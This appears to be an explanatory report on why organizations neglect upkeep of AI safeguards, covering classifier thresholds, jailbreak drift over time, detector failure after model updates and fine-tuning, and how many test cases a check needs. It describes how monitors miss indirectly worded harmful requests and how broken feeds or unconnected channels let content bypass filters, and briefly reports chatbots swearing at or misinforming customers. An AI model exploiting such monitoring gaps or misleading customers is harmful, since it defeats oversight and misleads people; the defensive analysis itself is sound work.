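# Why organizations underinvest in tuning and maintaining AI safeguards

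## What AI safeguards are and what upkeep they need

An AI safeguard is a tool or procedure that an organization uses with an AI model to prevent, catch or limit harm. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a queue of suspicious conversations that employees read each morning. The developer, the company that builds the model, usually supplies some safeguards with it. The deployer, the organization that uses the model in its own work or products, decides how strict they should be and often adds more.

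Safeguards need upkeep long after installation because attackers try new wording, customers ask about new products, the developer replaces the underlying model, and the deployer changes its own policies. Upkeep consists of tuning and maintenance. Tuning means adjusting a safeguard's thresholds, rules or training to fit the traffic and policies it now faces. Maintenance means keeping it connected, current, tested and staffed. Many organizations appear to neglect this work, though the evidence is indirect. Neglect is hard to confirm partly because people make the same complaint ("the filter doesn't work") about several different failures.

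### One request through the layers

A hypothetical shop sells household goods and runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. A customer writes that drain cleaner has leaked onto a bottle of bleach in her parcel. She asks for a refund and wants to know whether the fumes are dangerous.

Access rules apply before any software examines the message. They determine who may use the chatbot and what it may do. For example, the shop might require customers to sign in, and might let the chatbot look up an order but not pay out more than $50. Developers also set access rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's preparations for releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, which include restricting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

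The message then reaches an input classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a text is harmful. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that rates each prompt for four kinds of harm (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) on four levels of severity, from safe to high. By default, it blocks anything rated medium or above, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. If a badly set filter mistakes a customer's question about spreading toxic fumes for a threat, the customer gets an error message instead of an answer.

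If the message passes, the model may still refuse, because developers train their models to decline certain requests. This refusal training changes the model itself, so it is not strictly a safeguard placed around the model, but every safeguard works in combination with it. OpenAI tested Astra on cybersecurity jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into dropping its restrictions, and it refused 91.5% of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an option between refusing and answering freely, in which a classifier's warning can prompt the system to add instructions that steer the model's reply.

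Suppose the model tells the customer to open a window and keep the bottles apart, and links to the returns form. An output classifier then scores that answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its moderation models, when an application streams an answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the whole answer is complete. By then, a shop that displays the text as it streams has already shown it to the customer.

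An activity monitor looks for patterns across many messages or accounts. For example, forty leaking parcels from the same address in a month suggest refund fraud, even though one would be ordinary. Anthropic's monitoring summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for problems that no single message would reveal. An employee can review whatever the monitor or the classifiers flag and either confirm the problem or clear the customer.

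### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Many classifiers return a score. OpenAI's moderation models give one between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. A higher score means the model is more confident that the harm is present. The threshold is the score above which the safeguard blocks or flags an item. The invented figures below show what happens to 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, after the shop opens a voice channel that nobody has connected to the filter.

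| What happened to the request | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter scored it and flagged it | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Filter scored it and let it pass | 10 | 722 | 732 |
| Filter never received it | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Coverage, the share of relevant activity that passes through the safeguard, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The filter let through 10 of the 40 harmful items it scored, so its miss rate (called the false negative rate in technical papers) is 25%. It flagged 38 of the 760 harmless items it scored, so its false alarm rate (the false positive rate) is 5%. Of all 50 harmful requests, 20 (40%) reached the model, but a manager who looks only at the filter's own records would report that it misses 25%.

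Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a lower setting catches 36 of the 40 harmful requests but flags 114 of the 760 harmless ones. The review queue grows from 68 items to 150, and the ten harmful requests in the voice channel still get through because the filter never receives them. False alarms also make up a larger share of the queue when harm is rarer. If only 5 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the original error rates held, the filter would catch 3 of them and raise about 40 false alarms.

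Measured results show the same tradeoff. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives counts for a filter called Jev, which blocks prompts with high scores and sends the answers to prompts with middling scores for a second check. Without Jev, the model under test answered 349 of 520 harmful prompts from one collection and 178 of 200 from another. Jev blocked 517 of the 520 and 181 of the 200 at the input. It also blocked 24 harmless prompts, while the model alone had refused two. The software that counted the model's refusals reported three because it misclassified a friendly answer, so the tools used to test safeguards need checking too.

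Some error is unavoidable for some policies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, when a model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. Without such an algorithm, a guard will block some permitted outputs or pass some forbidden ones, however well it is engineered. The proof does not establish how often these errors occur in practice, so deployers have to measure that.

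Deployers need to check a safeguard's coverage as well as its error rates, because content it never checked can appear to have passed. Microsoft's filter does not cover the company's audio models. If the filter is down, requests go through unfiltered with the usual success code, and the only sign is an error note that the deployer's software must look for. When someone submits an image alone, OpenAI's moderation model returns a score of 0 in categories that support only text, which a careless reader could mistake for a clean result.

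### The upkeep jobs and who does them

Six jobs make up most of the upkeep, and the developer and deployer usually split them roughly as shown below. If the deployer bought its filter separately from an outside vendor, the vendor does the developer's part.

| Job | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Try old and new attacks on each new model or classifier | Repeat its own tests after any change of model, instructions or product |
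| Moving thresholds | Set sensible defaults | Fit the settings to its own traffic |
| Retraining | Nearly all of it | Report errors and supply examples |
| Rewriting rules | Usage policies | Blocklists, scripts, limits on what the chatbot may do |
| Connecting new products | Extend safeguards to new formats, such as audio | Attach them to every application |
| Staffing the review queue | Investigate serious misuse across customers | Read and resolve its own flags |

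Deployers cannot leave retesting to the developer. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that developers update hosted models without changing the version number, and that these silent updates can disrupt safety constraints as well as other behavior. In the paper's exploratory trials, tests aimed at specific risks revealed regressions that overall performance figures had hidden. Cloud companies offer tools for this kind of testing. For example, Amazon Web Services' *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that lets customers count false alarms and misses before the filter blocks anyone.

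A threshold that worked well can become unsuitable when the developer updates the model that produces the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, and warns that policies built on those scores "may need recalibration over time". A threshold of 0.6 that suited last year's scores may be too strict or too lax for this year's. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) covers a related problem, in which detectors that read a model's internal activity stay fixed while the model changes.

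There is little public evidence on retraining in live use. One exception is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes an automated system that has driven most updates to the security company Sangfor's commercial guardrail since April 2026. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threat scenarios on its own. On six emerging threats, the updated guardrail, with 1.7 billion parameters, overtook fixed ones with up to 9 billion. That is encouraging for upkeep, but the fixed guardrails were not updated for the new threats, and the product's makers had an interest in the result.

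Rules in an AI system can become outdated without anyone noticing. Early in 2026, the shopping assistant of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, began telling customers about its "mother". In *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026), Uri Gal traced the remarks to scripts several years old, which the system probably used when a customer typed something that looked like a birthdate. Woolworths removed the scripts after customers complained. They were not safeguards, but a blocklist or a list of forbidden topics can also outlive its purpose, and customers are less likely to notice.

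A safeguard needs further work after it is first connected to an application. According to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, edits to a guardrail and new versions of it take effect in an application only after the customer switches the application over. An engineer can therefore repair a filter, see it pass every test, and leave the live chatbot running the old one. Microsoft lets customers attach different filter settings to different deployments, and its protection against malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default.

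A developer may run the detection and leave the customer to review what it flags. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes this arrangement. Automated systems search for signs of serious misuse and send flags to the customer's own staff, so Anthropic employees don't need to see them. Banks and law firms had good confidentiality reasons for wanting this. But if a customer assigns nobody to review the flags, they go unread and the detection serves no purpose.

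AWS, in *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock*, calls configuration a responsibility it shares with its customers. This makes sense because only the developer can retrain its classifier, but it needs the deployer to configure safeguards for questions that only the deployer knows its customers ask. However, each side may assume that the other is doing the work. Courts may not excuse deployers who assume this. Gal recounts that Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a refund that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

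### Never effective, less effective, or underfunded

A safeguard may fail because it never worked, rather than because it was neglected. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests and worded each at three levels of bluntness without changing its intent. The model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest form and 340 in their most indirect. Karne tested seven monitors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard, flagged 94% of the blunt requests but only 4% of the indirect ones that the model answered. The best guard caught 55% of those.

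Those thresholds were new, so poor upkeep can't explain the misses. A company that tested only with blunt requests would have recorded an excellent result on the first day and, after a bad incident, might have wrongly concluded that its filter had decayed. Further training on requests at all levels of bluntness raised one guard's catch rate on the requests that matter from 24% to 89%, so it can be worth spending money on a safeguard even if it never worked.

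Showing that a safeguard has become less effective requires comparable measurements from two dates. A fall in the number of flags is not enough evidence, since attacks may have become rarer. The British delivery firm DPD had used AI in its chatbot for years before January 2024, when the chatbot swore at a customer and, at his request, wrote a poem criticizing the company. Fortune (2024) reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before. That explanation is consistent with a safeguard suddenly becoming less effective, but without an earlier test, it is hard to rule out that this customer was the first to ask the chatbot to swear.

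An organization underinvests in upkeep when spending another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm, including harm to outsiders. Suppose another $10,000 a year of tuning would save the shop $6,000 in complaints and fraud, and save its customers $9,000 in losses that the shop never has to repay. The shop would lose $4,000 by paying for the tuning, so it has good financial reason not to, but it is still underinvesting because the $10,000 would prevent $15,000 of harm. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) uses the same reasoning to argue that private firms may rationally spend less on computer security than would be best for society.

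An organization can spend little on safeguards without underinvesting. A museum chatbot that only gives opening hours may need an afternoon of testing every few months, and a developer may already do most of the upkeep for a small deployer. Extra spending can also fail to improve protection. When Karne combined all seven monitors without allowing more false alarms, they let through 184 of 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The best single monitor let through 153. Stricter filters also turn away honest customers, and that loss has to be weighed against the harm they prevent. Even a large budget is too small if the next dollar would still prevent several dollars of harm.

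### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about neglected upkeep comes from outside AI. Implementation science, which developed largely in health care, studies whether clinics keep up a new practice after the initial support ends. Economists of information technology study what companies spend on adapting their work to a new system, beyond the price of the system. Research on process improvement, much of it in factories, examines why teams drop preventive work when they fall behind on orders. These findings apply to AI safeguards by analogy. The analogy is weakest where an opponent is trying to defeat the safeguard, a problem that a hospital's hand-washing routine, for example, does not face.

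Direct evidence is thin, partly because safeguards for language models are only a few years old and partly because the companies that run them hold the logs. Most published tests measure a fixed filter at a single moment, so they cannot reveal decline. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the effectiveness of current measures as often uncertain and variable over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists keeping monitors accurate as users and models change as one of the field's unsolved problems. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that researchers have yet to settle the more basic problem of how to retest an application's safety after each update.

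## How safeguards lose effect and how to test for it

A safeguard can lose effect when attacks, customers, models or policies change. It can also lose effect when the deployer trains the model further, launches a product without connecting it to the safeguard, or breaks the safeguard's data feed. Researchers have measured the effects of new attacks and model changes, but the evidence for the other causes is mostly individual cases and reasoning.

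### New attacks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest public measurement. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from users of a public chatbot. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where users posted and voted on them. The votes did not measure how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers estimated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day, favoring those with many or fast-rising votes. They took another 900 from a collection gathered on internet forums and checked the labels by hand.

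The researchers trained a filter on the first month of data and then left it unchanged for nine months. With false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless queries, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They also tried retraining the filter every week. In one version, people labeled all the new queries. In another, the filter learned from its own labels for them, which takes almost no staff time. The table gives the share of attacks caught over the whole period.

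| Weekly retraining | One month of human-labeled data to start, 0.1% false alarms | One week of human-labeled data to start, 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| On human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| On the filter's own labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |

When the filter started with a month of good data, the free labels worked as well as the human ones. In the final month, the self-retrained filter caught 99.7% of attacks while the frozen one caught 94.5%, and retraining monthly did as well as retraining weekly. Piet and colleagues think this worked because attacks changed slowly, so each week's popular attacks looked enough like the previous week's for the filter to label them correctly.

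Self-labeling worked much less well when the filter started with little human-labeled data. With only a week of such data, a filter that retrained on its own labels every two months caught 95.5%, the same as one that never retrained. The self-retrained filter also failed on attacks unlike any in the data, because it cannot learn from an attack it has already labeled harmless. In tests with two kinds of computer-generated attack, it caught only 10% and 14% of those that drew harmful answers. A slower check, which tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model produce harmful answers, caught 51% and 79%.

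These results are a poor basis for forecasting. The data are three years old, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or design around it. They included only human-written, single-message attacks that worked for many different harmful requests. An attacker who can probe a particular filter might defeat it much sooner. On the other hand, the 3,000 attacks from the website came from just 76 basic prompts, so a few popular new prompts could account for much of the rise. Even so, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites this study as its evidence that detectors degrade over time.

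New attacks do not always defeat an old filter. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes a detector calibrated on ten kinds of attack and tested on three others. Its statistical guarantee mostly held, with occasional failures. A new attack also matters less if staff can respond quickly. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Sangfor's staff used to take from a few days to two weeks to update the company's guardrail by hand for each new threat. They could handle three or four threats a month, while new attack variants appeared daily.

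### New questions and new rules

A filter can also become less accurate when honest customers start asking about different things. Suppose the household-goods shop from the previous section starts selling pest control. Customers ask which poison kills rats fastest and how much of it would harm a dog. A filter tuned for questions about kettles and bleach may flag many of these messages, which would raise its false alarm rate even though neither the filter nor the attackers have changed.

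A change of policy alters which decisions count as mistakes. If a shop decides that its chatbot must no longer give dosage advice, a safeguard that still allows such answers is now making mistakes, even though it was right to allow them before. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a similar case at a bank, which found that Sangfor's guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling. The requests were written in ordinary language and did not resemble attacks, and nobody had trained the guardrail on gambling.

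When the policy changes, retraining a filter on its own labels will not help, because those labels reflect the old policy. Piet and colleagues assumed that the correct label for a prompt never changes, so their encouraging results do not cover this case.

### Updated models under old detectors

A filter that reads only text gives the same text the same score regardless of which model the product uses. It may still protect the product less well after a model update, because the new model refuses different requests and writes different answers. Detectors that read a model's internal activity are more vulnerable to updates. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text's content, and a small classifier can learn to recognize harmful requests from those numbers. The classifier is fast and needs little compute, but a new version of the model may represent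 the same text with different numbers.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, trained classifiers to recognize toxic comments from a model's internal representations, then simulated a model update by adding random noise to those representations. The classifiers' AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

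While this happened, the classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of their errors had a confidence above 0.8. A manager who watched average confidence for signs of trouble could easily have missed a complete failure.

The paper's formula implies that the noise that caused this was much larger than the paper says. The paper calls the noise tiny, equivalent to turning the representation by about one degree. Each representation is a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, and the formula adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. In so many dimensions, random noise points almost at right angles to the original vector, so the vector turns by about arctan(0.6), which is 31 degrees. The paper reports nearly random performance at a noise level of 0.028, which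 turns the vector by about 40 degrees. One degree would be correct if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector.

The researchers also tried moving every representation by the same small step, for which 0.02 does mean about one degree. But a shared step adds nearly the same amount to every score, which should leave the ranking almost intact, so the collapse they report in this case is hard to explain. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift in production among the critical unknowns. Their experiment is good evidence that confidence is a poor warning signal, but weak evidence that routine updates destroy detectors.

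Real updates have so far produced a milder and less obvious failure. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim compared public models with their published successors. They trained a detector on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran it unchanged on the new one. In one case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the detector caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC changed by less than one percentage point in both cases.

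For example, suppose harmless messages score around 2, harmful ones score around 6, and the filter blocks anything above 5. An update then adds 4 to every score. The AUC doesn't change, because harmful messages still score higher than harmless ones, but the filter now blocks most harmless messages too. A vendor that reports only the AUC would report no change to the deployer.

Across 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of nine comparisons, most of which replaced a raw text-predicting model with a version trained to follow instructions. Few live products would make that switch. In the other nine comparisons, mostly between models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups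 also differed in their data and in how the detector read the prompts, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the gap to the kind of update alone. For a deployer, three large changes in nine updates still justify a test after each one.

### Fine-tuning by the deployer

Deployers also change models themselves. The shop might fine-tune its rented model (train it further) on several thousand old conversations so that it writes in the shop's style. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how fine-tuning affects detectors that read a model's internal activity, using two small open models, four kinds of detector and 2,520 combinations of settings.

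Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least five points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about one case in seven, it left the detector with an AUC below 70%, which Duan counted as unusable. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run, caused a drop that large in at most 3.3% of cases and left no detector unusable. Detectors of personal information degraded most, and those that distinguished dangerous requests from safe ones that sound dangerous degraded least.

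The reported margins of error are fairly narrow (40% to 47% for the most common method), but they are calculated as if hundreds of cases were independent, although all come from the same two models and four detectors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) supports the main contrast, finding that training one model on only 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of ordinary detectors by 8.1 points, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

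Fine-tuning a model to make it safer can cause the same problem. Shire and Kim found that training on safety examples shifted a detector's false alarm rate more than the same amount of general training did. A deployer could therefore improve the model's refusals and damage its detector with the same fine-tuning. The damage is often repairable, since detectors that Duan retrained on the new model typically regained about 98% of the AUC they had lost.

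### Unconnected products and broken feeds

Protection can fall even when the filter's accuracy doesn't change, as the shop's unconnected voice channel shows. The same can happen with any new product that nobody connects to the filter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that some ways of reaching a model lack certain safeguard components, which can make them easier to attack.

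A broken feed is harder to notice, because the filter still appears to be running. Suppose an engineer renames the field that holds the customer's message. The filter then receives empty text, scores it as harmless, and records 1,000 successful checks a day. The number of flags drops to zero, which a manager may take as a sign that customers have stopped sending harmful messages.

A feed can also break partially. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words, so Piet and colleagues had to split longer prompts to test it. If the shop connected a similar filter to its email channel and the software cut off long emails, the filter would never check the end of them. Published tests rarely reveal such failures, because researchers usually send test items straight to the filter.

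### What the 91% figure measured

People who sell or recommend monitoring often say that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time, a figure from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The study applied four standard forecasting methods to 32 datasets, making 128 combinations. The models predicted the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks. The study did not test safeguards, language models or attacks.

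For each combination, the researchers ran 20,000 simulations. In each one, they trained a model on a year of data, picked a later date at random, and divided the model's error on that date by its error at the time of training. They reported degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations but did not state how large or lasting an increase in error had to be to count as degradation. Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after performing well for the first year, while a simpler method remained reliable throughout.

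NannyML (2023), a monitoring company, helped spread the result, and another vendor, Fiddler AI, made it a headline in *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. The original study was about forecasting, but it supports a useful warning for safeguards that a model can become less accurate even when its data contain no sudden change. It gives no estimate of how many AI safeguards decay, or how fast.

### Safeguards that became stronger

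Some safeguards have improved since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works for many harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one.

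In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000 for each model. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to find.

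Both organizations attribute the stronger results to sustained work. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into it. FAR.AI credits more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses. Neither published the companies' spending, so these are informed judgments rather than measured effects. The comparisons are also between different systems, and part of the improvement came from adding new kinds of safeguard rather than maintaining existing ones.

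Progress has been uneven even within one product. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the UK institute's Xander Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A strong result on biology therefore gives little assurance to a deployer worried mainly about fraud or harassment.

These gains may not last without more work. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system covered by its trends report, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method of finding them in the best-defended systems. FAR.AI warns that its results apply only to the attacks it ran. Together with the JailbreaksOverTime results, this evidence suggests that a filter that isn't updated tends to get worse against new attacks, while a company that keeps investing can stay ahead of many of them for a time.

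### Fixed tests and fresh tests

Suppose the shop tests its filter on the same 500 labeled messages every month. If the filter reads only text and nobody has changed it, its score will stay at 98% even if many new attacks get through. To find out whether the filter still works on current messages, the shop needs to test it on recent ones that somebody has labeled.

The fixed set is still worth keeping because a change in its score means that something inside the system has changed, such as the filter's settings, the underlying model or the software that connects them. Other causes of decay need different tests.

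| Cause | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| New attacks | Collect and label recent attacks, then count the misses |
| Changed ordinary traffic | Sample recent harmless messages and count the false alarms |
| Updated or fine-tuned model | Rerun the fixed set through the new model at the existing threshold |
| Changed policy | Relabel the fixed set under the new policy and score it again |
| Unconnected product | Send a marked test message through every product and look for it in the filter's log |
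| Broken data feed | Compare the text that the filter received with the text that the tester sent |

Organizations can find new attacks through customer complaints, staff who try to break the system, published research and security forums. Sangfor's staff use all of these and gather at least 30 examples of a new technique before updating the guardrail. Outside researchers are another source, but the deployer or developer has to make reporting easy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

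Deployers need to check borrowed test cases against their own definition of harm. When Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts labeled as jailbreaks in an existing collection, only about 900 fit their purpose. Many of the rest were elaborate stories designed to draw out explicit content, which might matter much more to some deployers than to others. The shop should also keep its test cases out of the filter's training data, since a filter may recognize a case it was trained on and still miss a slightly different one.

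When a filter's miss rate rises, testers should rule out the possibility that they have just become better at writing attacks. One way to check is to run the old filter and a freshly retrained one on the same cases. In the last month of the JailbreaksOverTime data, the retrained filter caught nearly everything while the old one did not, so the attacks were not too hard to catch. The gap of about five points also directly estimates how much retraining helped. If both filters had missed the same attacks, the organization would have had a reason to look for a better filter instead of retraining this one.

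Watching a filter's scores for unusual changes can show when its false alarm rate has shifted, without the slow work of labeling new prompts. After a model update, Shire and Kim counted how many stored prompts, already known to be harmless, now crossed the threshold. In one large set of comparisons, this count caught 94% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and it correctly cleared 89% of the others.

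Misses are much harder to see this way, because an attack that fools a filter gets the same score as an innocent message. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested alarms that watch for changes in scores. With groups of 200 items, the alarms did not reliably detect when a small set of real attacks arrived, whichever classifier produced the scores. One classifier scored the attacks at about 0.01, as if they were safe text. Score monitoring takes little effort and is a useful supplement, but somebody still has to label some attacks.

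### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the shop collects 200 fresh attacks. A filter with a miss rate of 0.2% would miss 0.4 of them on average, and a filter with a miss rate of 5.5% would miss 11. The shop could decide in advance to investigate if the filter misses three or more. A filter still at 0.2% would trigger an investigation less than 1% of the time, and one that had decayed to 5.5% would fail to trigger one about one time in a thousand. So 200 attacks are enough to detect a decline as large as the one in JailbreaksOverTime.

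Two hundred attacks are too few to reveal a smaller decline. If the miss rate had risen from 0.2% to 1%, five times as many attacks would get through, but the filter would miss only two of the 200 on average, and the shop would investigate about a third of the time. If the shop instead tested 1,000 attacks and investigated whenever the filter missed six or more, it would detect the same decline about 93% of the time. If the miss rate were still 0.2%, just under 2% of these larger tests would lead to a needless investigation.

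A perfect score on 200 attacks also rules out only miss rates above about 1.5%, by the usual 95% standard. A filter with miss rate p has a (1 − p)²⁰⁰ chance of catching all 200, which is still 5% when p is 1.5%. The shop would need about 1,500 attacks without a miss to rule out a rate above 0.2%. Results with several misses are imprecise too. Eleven misses in 200 would be strong evidence that the miss rate had risen above 0.2%, but the current rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

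Many real filters start with a much higher miss rate, and then even tests on large samples can fail to detect a serious decline. The shop's filter misses 25% of the attacks it scores. If the shop tests it on 200 attacks this year and another 200 next year, the miss rate would have to rise to about 38% for the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30%, it would need about 1,250 attacks in each test.

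These figures hold only if each attack is independent evidence. If an employee made 200 attacks by rewording ten basic prompts, they provide much less evidence, because a filter that catches one version of a prompt will probably catch most of the others. A standard way to approximate the equivalent number of independent attacks is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is how closely the results for those versions agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. With 20 versions of each prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the 200 attacks provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. Ten more basic prompts would therefore give the shop more evidence than another 200 rewordings of the same ten.

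Random samples of live traffic avoid this problem but contain few attacks. In the shop's earlier figures, 10 of the 732 messages the filter passed were harmful. An employee who read 200 of those 732 at random would expect to find about three harmful ones, enough to show that the filter misses some but far too few to track how often. Live samples are better for measuring false alarms, because harmless messages are plentiful. Even so, a low false alarm rate depends on a few unusual messages. Shire and Kim set a threshold to flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, so its position depended on roughly the ten highest scores, and a different thousand prompts could have moved it noticeably.

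A small deployer that can't label hundreds of attacks at once can label 50 a month and combine the results, for a total of 200 after four months. It would notice a sudden failure in the first batch, for example if a filter that usually misses almost nothing missed ten attacks. But it might take most of a year to recognize a gradual decline.

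## Setting thresholds and deciding how often to retune

Once testing has shown how often a safeguard makes mistakes, the organization has to decide how many misses and false alarms to accept, and how far to let the safeguard's performance decline before retuning it. A badly chosen threshold can waste most of a review team's time. With retuning, the problem is that the people who would benefit most are often outside the organization that pays for it.

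### False alarms when harm is rare

A large chatbot service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95 of the 100, and reviewers spend five minutes on each alert. The table compares two false alarm rates.

| | 1% false alarm rate | 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Total alerts a day | 10,094 | 1,095 |
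| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Reviewing time a day | 841 hours | 91 hours |

If reviewers work eight hours a day, the service needs 105 of them at the higher rate and 12 at the lower one.

The base rate is the share of requests that are harmful. Here it is 1 in 10,000, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful request that arrives. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one harmless request in 10,500. Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on computer networks, have the same problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) credits Axelsson with showing that when attacks are rare enough, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms.

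### Choosing a threshold

The table assumes that the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests at both false alarm rates, which would usually take a better filter. If the service instead raised the threshold on its existing filter and caught only 80, it would save about 750 hours of reviewing a day and miss 15 more harmful requests. At $40 an hour, that is $30,000 a day, or $2,000 for each extra miss. The service should therefore raise the threshold only if an average miss does less than $2,000 of harm.

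The same reasoning applies to a single alert. Five minutes of review costs $3.33. If a miss does $2,000 of harm, an alert is worth reading when the chance that it is real exceeds 1 in 600, so the best threshold is the score at which the chance equals 1 in 600. Staff have to label a sample of items at different scores to find that threshold, because a score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance of harm. If the filter blocks messages instead of sending them to reviewers, the deployer should also count the harm each false alarm does to the customer who gets no answer.

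This calculation assumes that somebody reads every alert. If the service had only 15 reviewers, they could read 1,440 alerts a day. At the lower threshold, reviewers who took alerts in order of arrival would get through 14% of them and find about 14 of the 95 harmful requests. At the higher threshold, they would read all 1,080 alerts and find all 80 harmful requests. The higher threshold would therefore find nearly six times as many harmful requests in practice, even though it misses more in tests. Sorting the lower threshold's alerts by score would also solve the problem, because reviewers would read the same 1,080 high-scoring alerts first.

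A deployer that cuts its review team should reconsider its threshold at the same time. Otherwise, the service may catch much less harm even though the filter's test results have not changed.

### Alerts that people stop acting on

When staff get more alerts than they can read, they may ignore the alerts, loosen the rules that produce them or switch those rules off. Studies have documented this in network security and hospital software, so their findings apply to AI safeguards by analogy. The closest match is the security operations center, a team that monitors an organization's network and investigates possible attacks.

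In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security center that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The security center's nine-member team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Reading even 24,000 would take 2,000 hours at five minutes each, though software has handled some alerts automatically since 2020.

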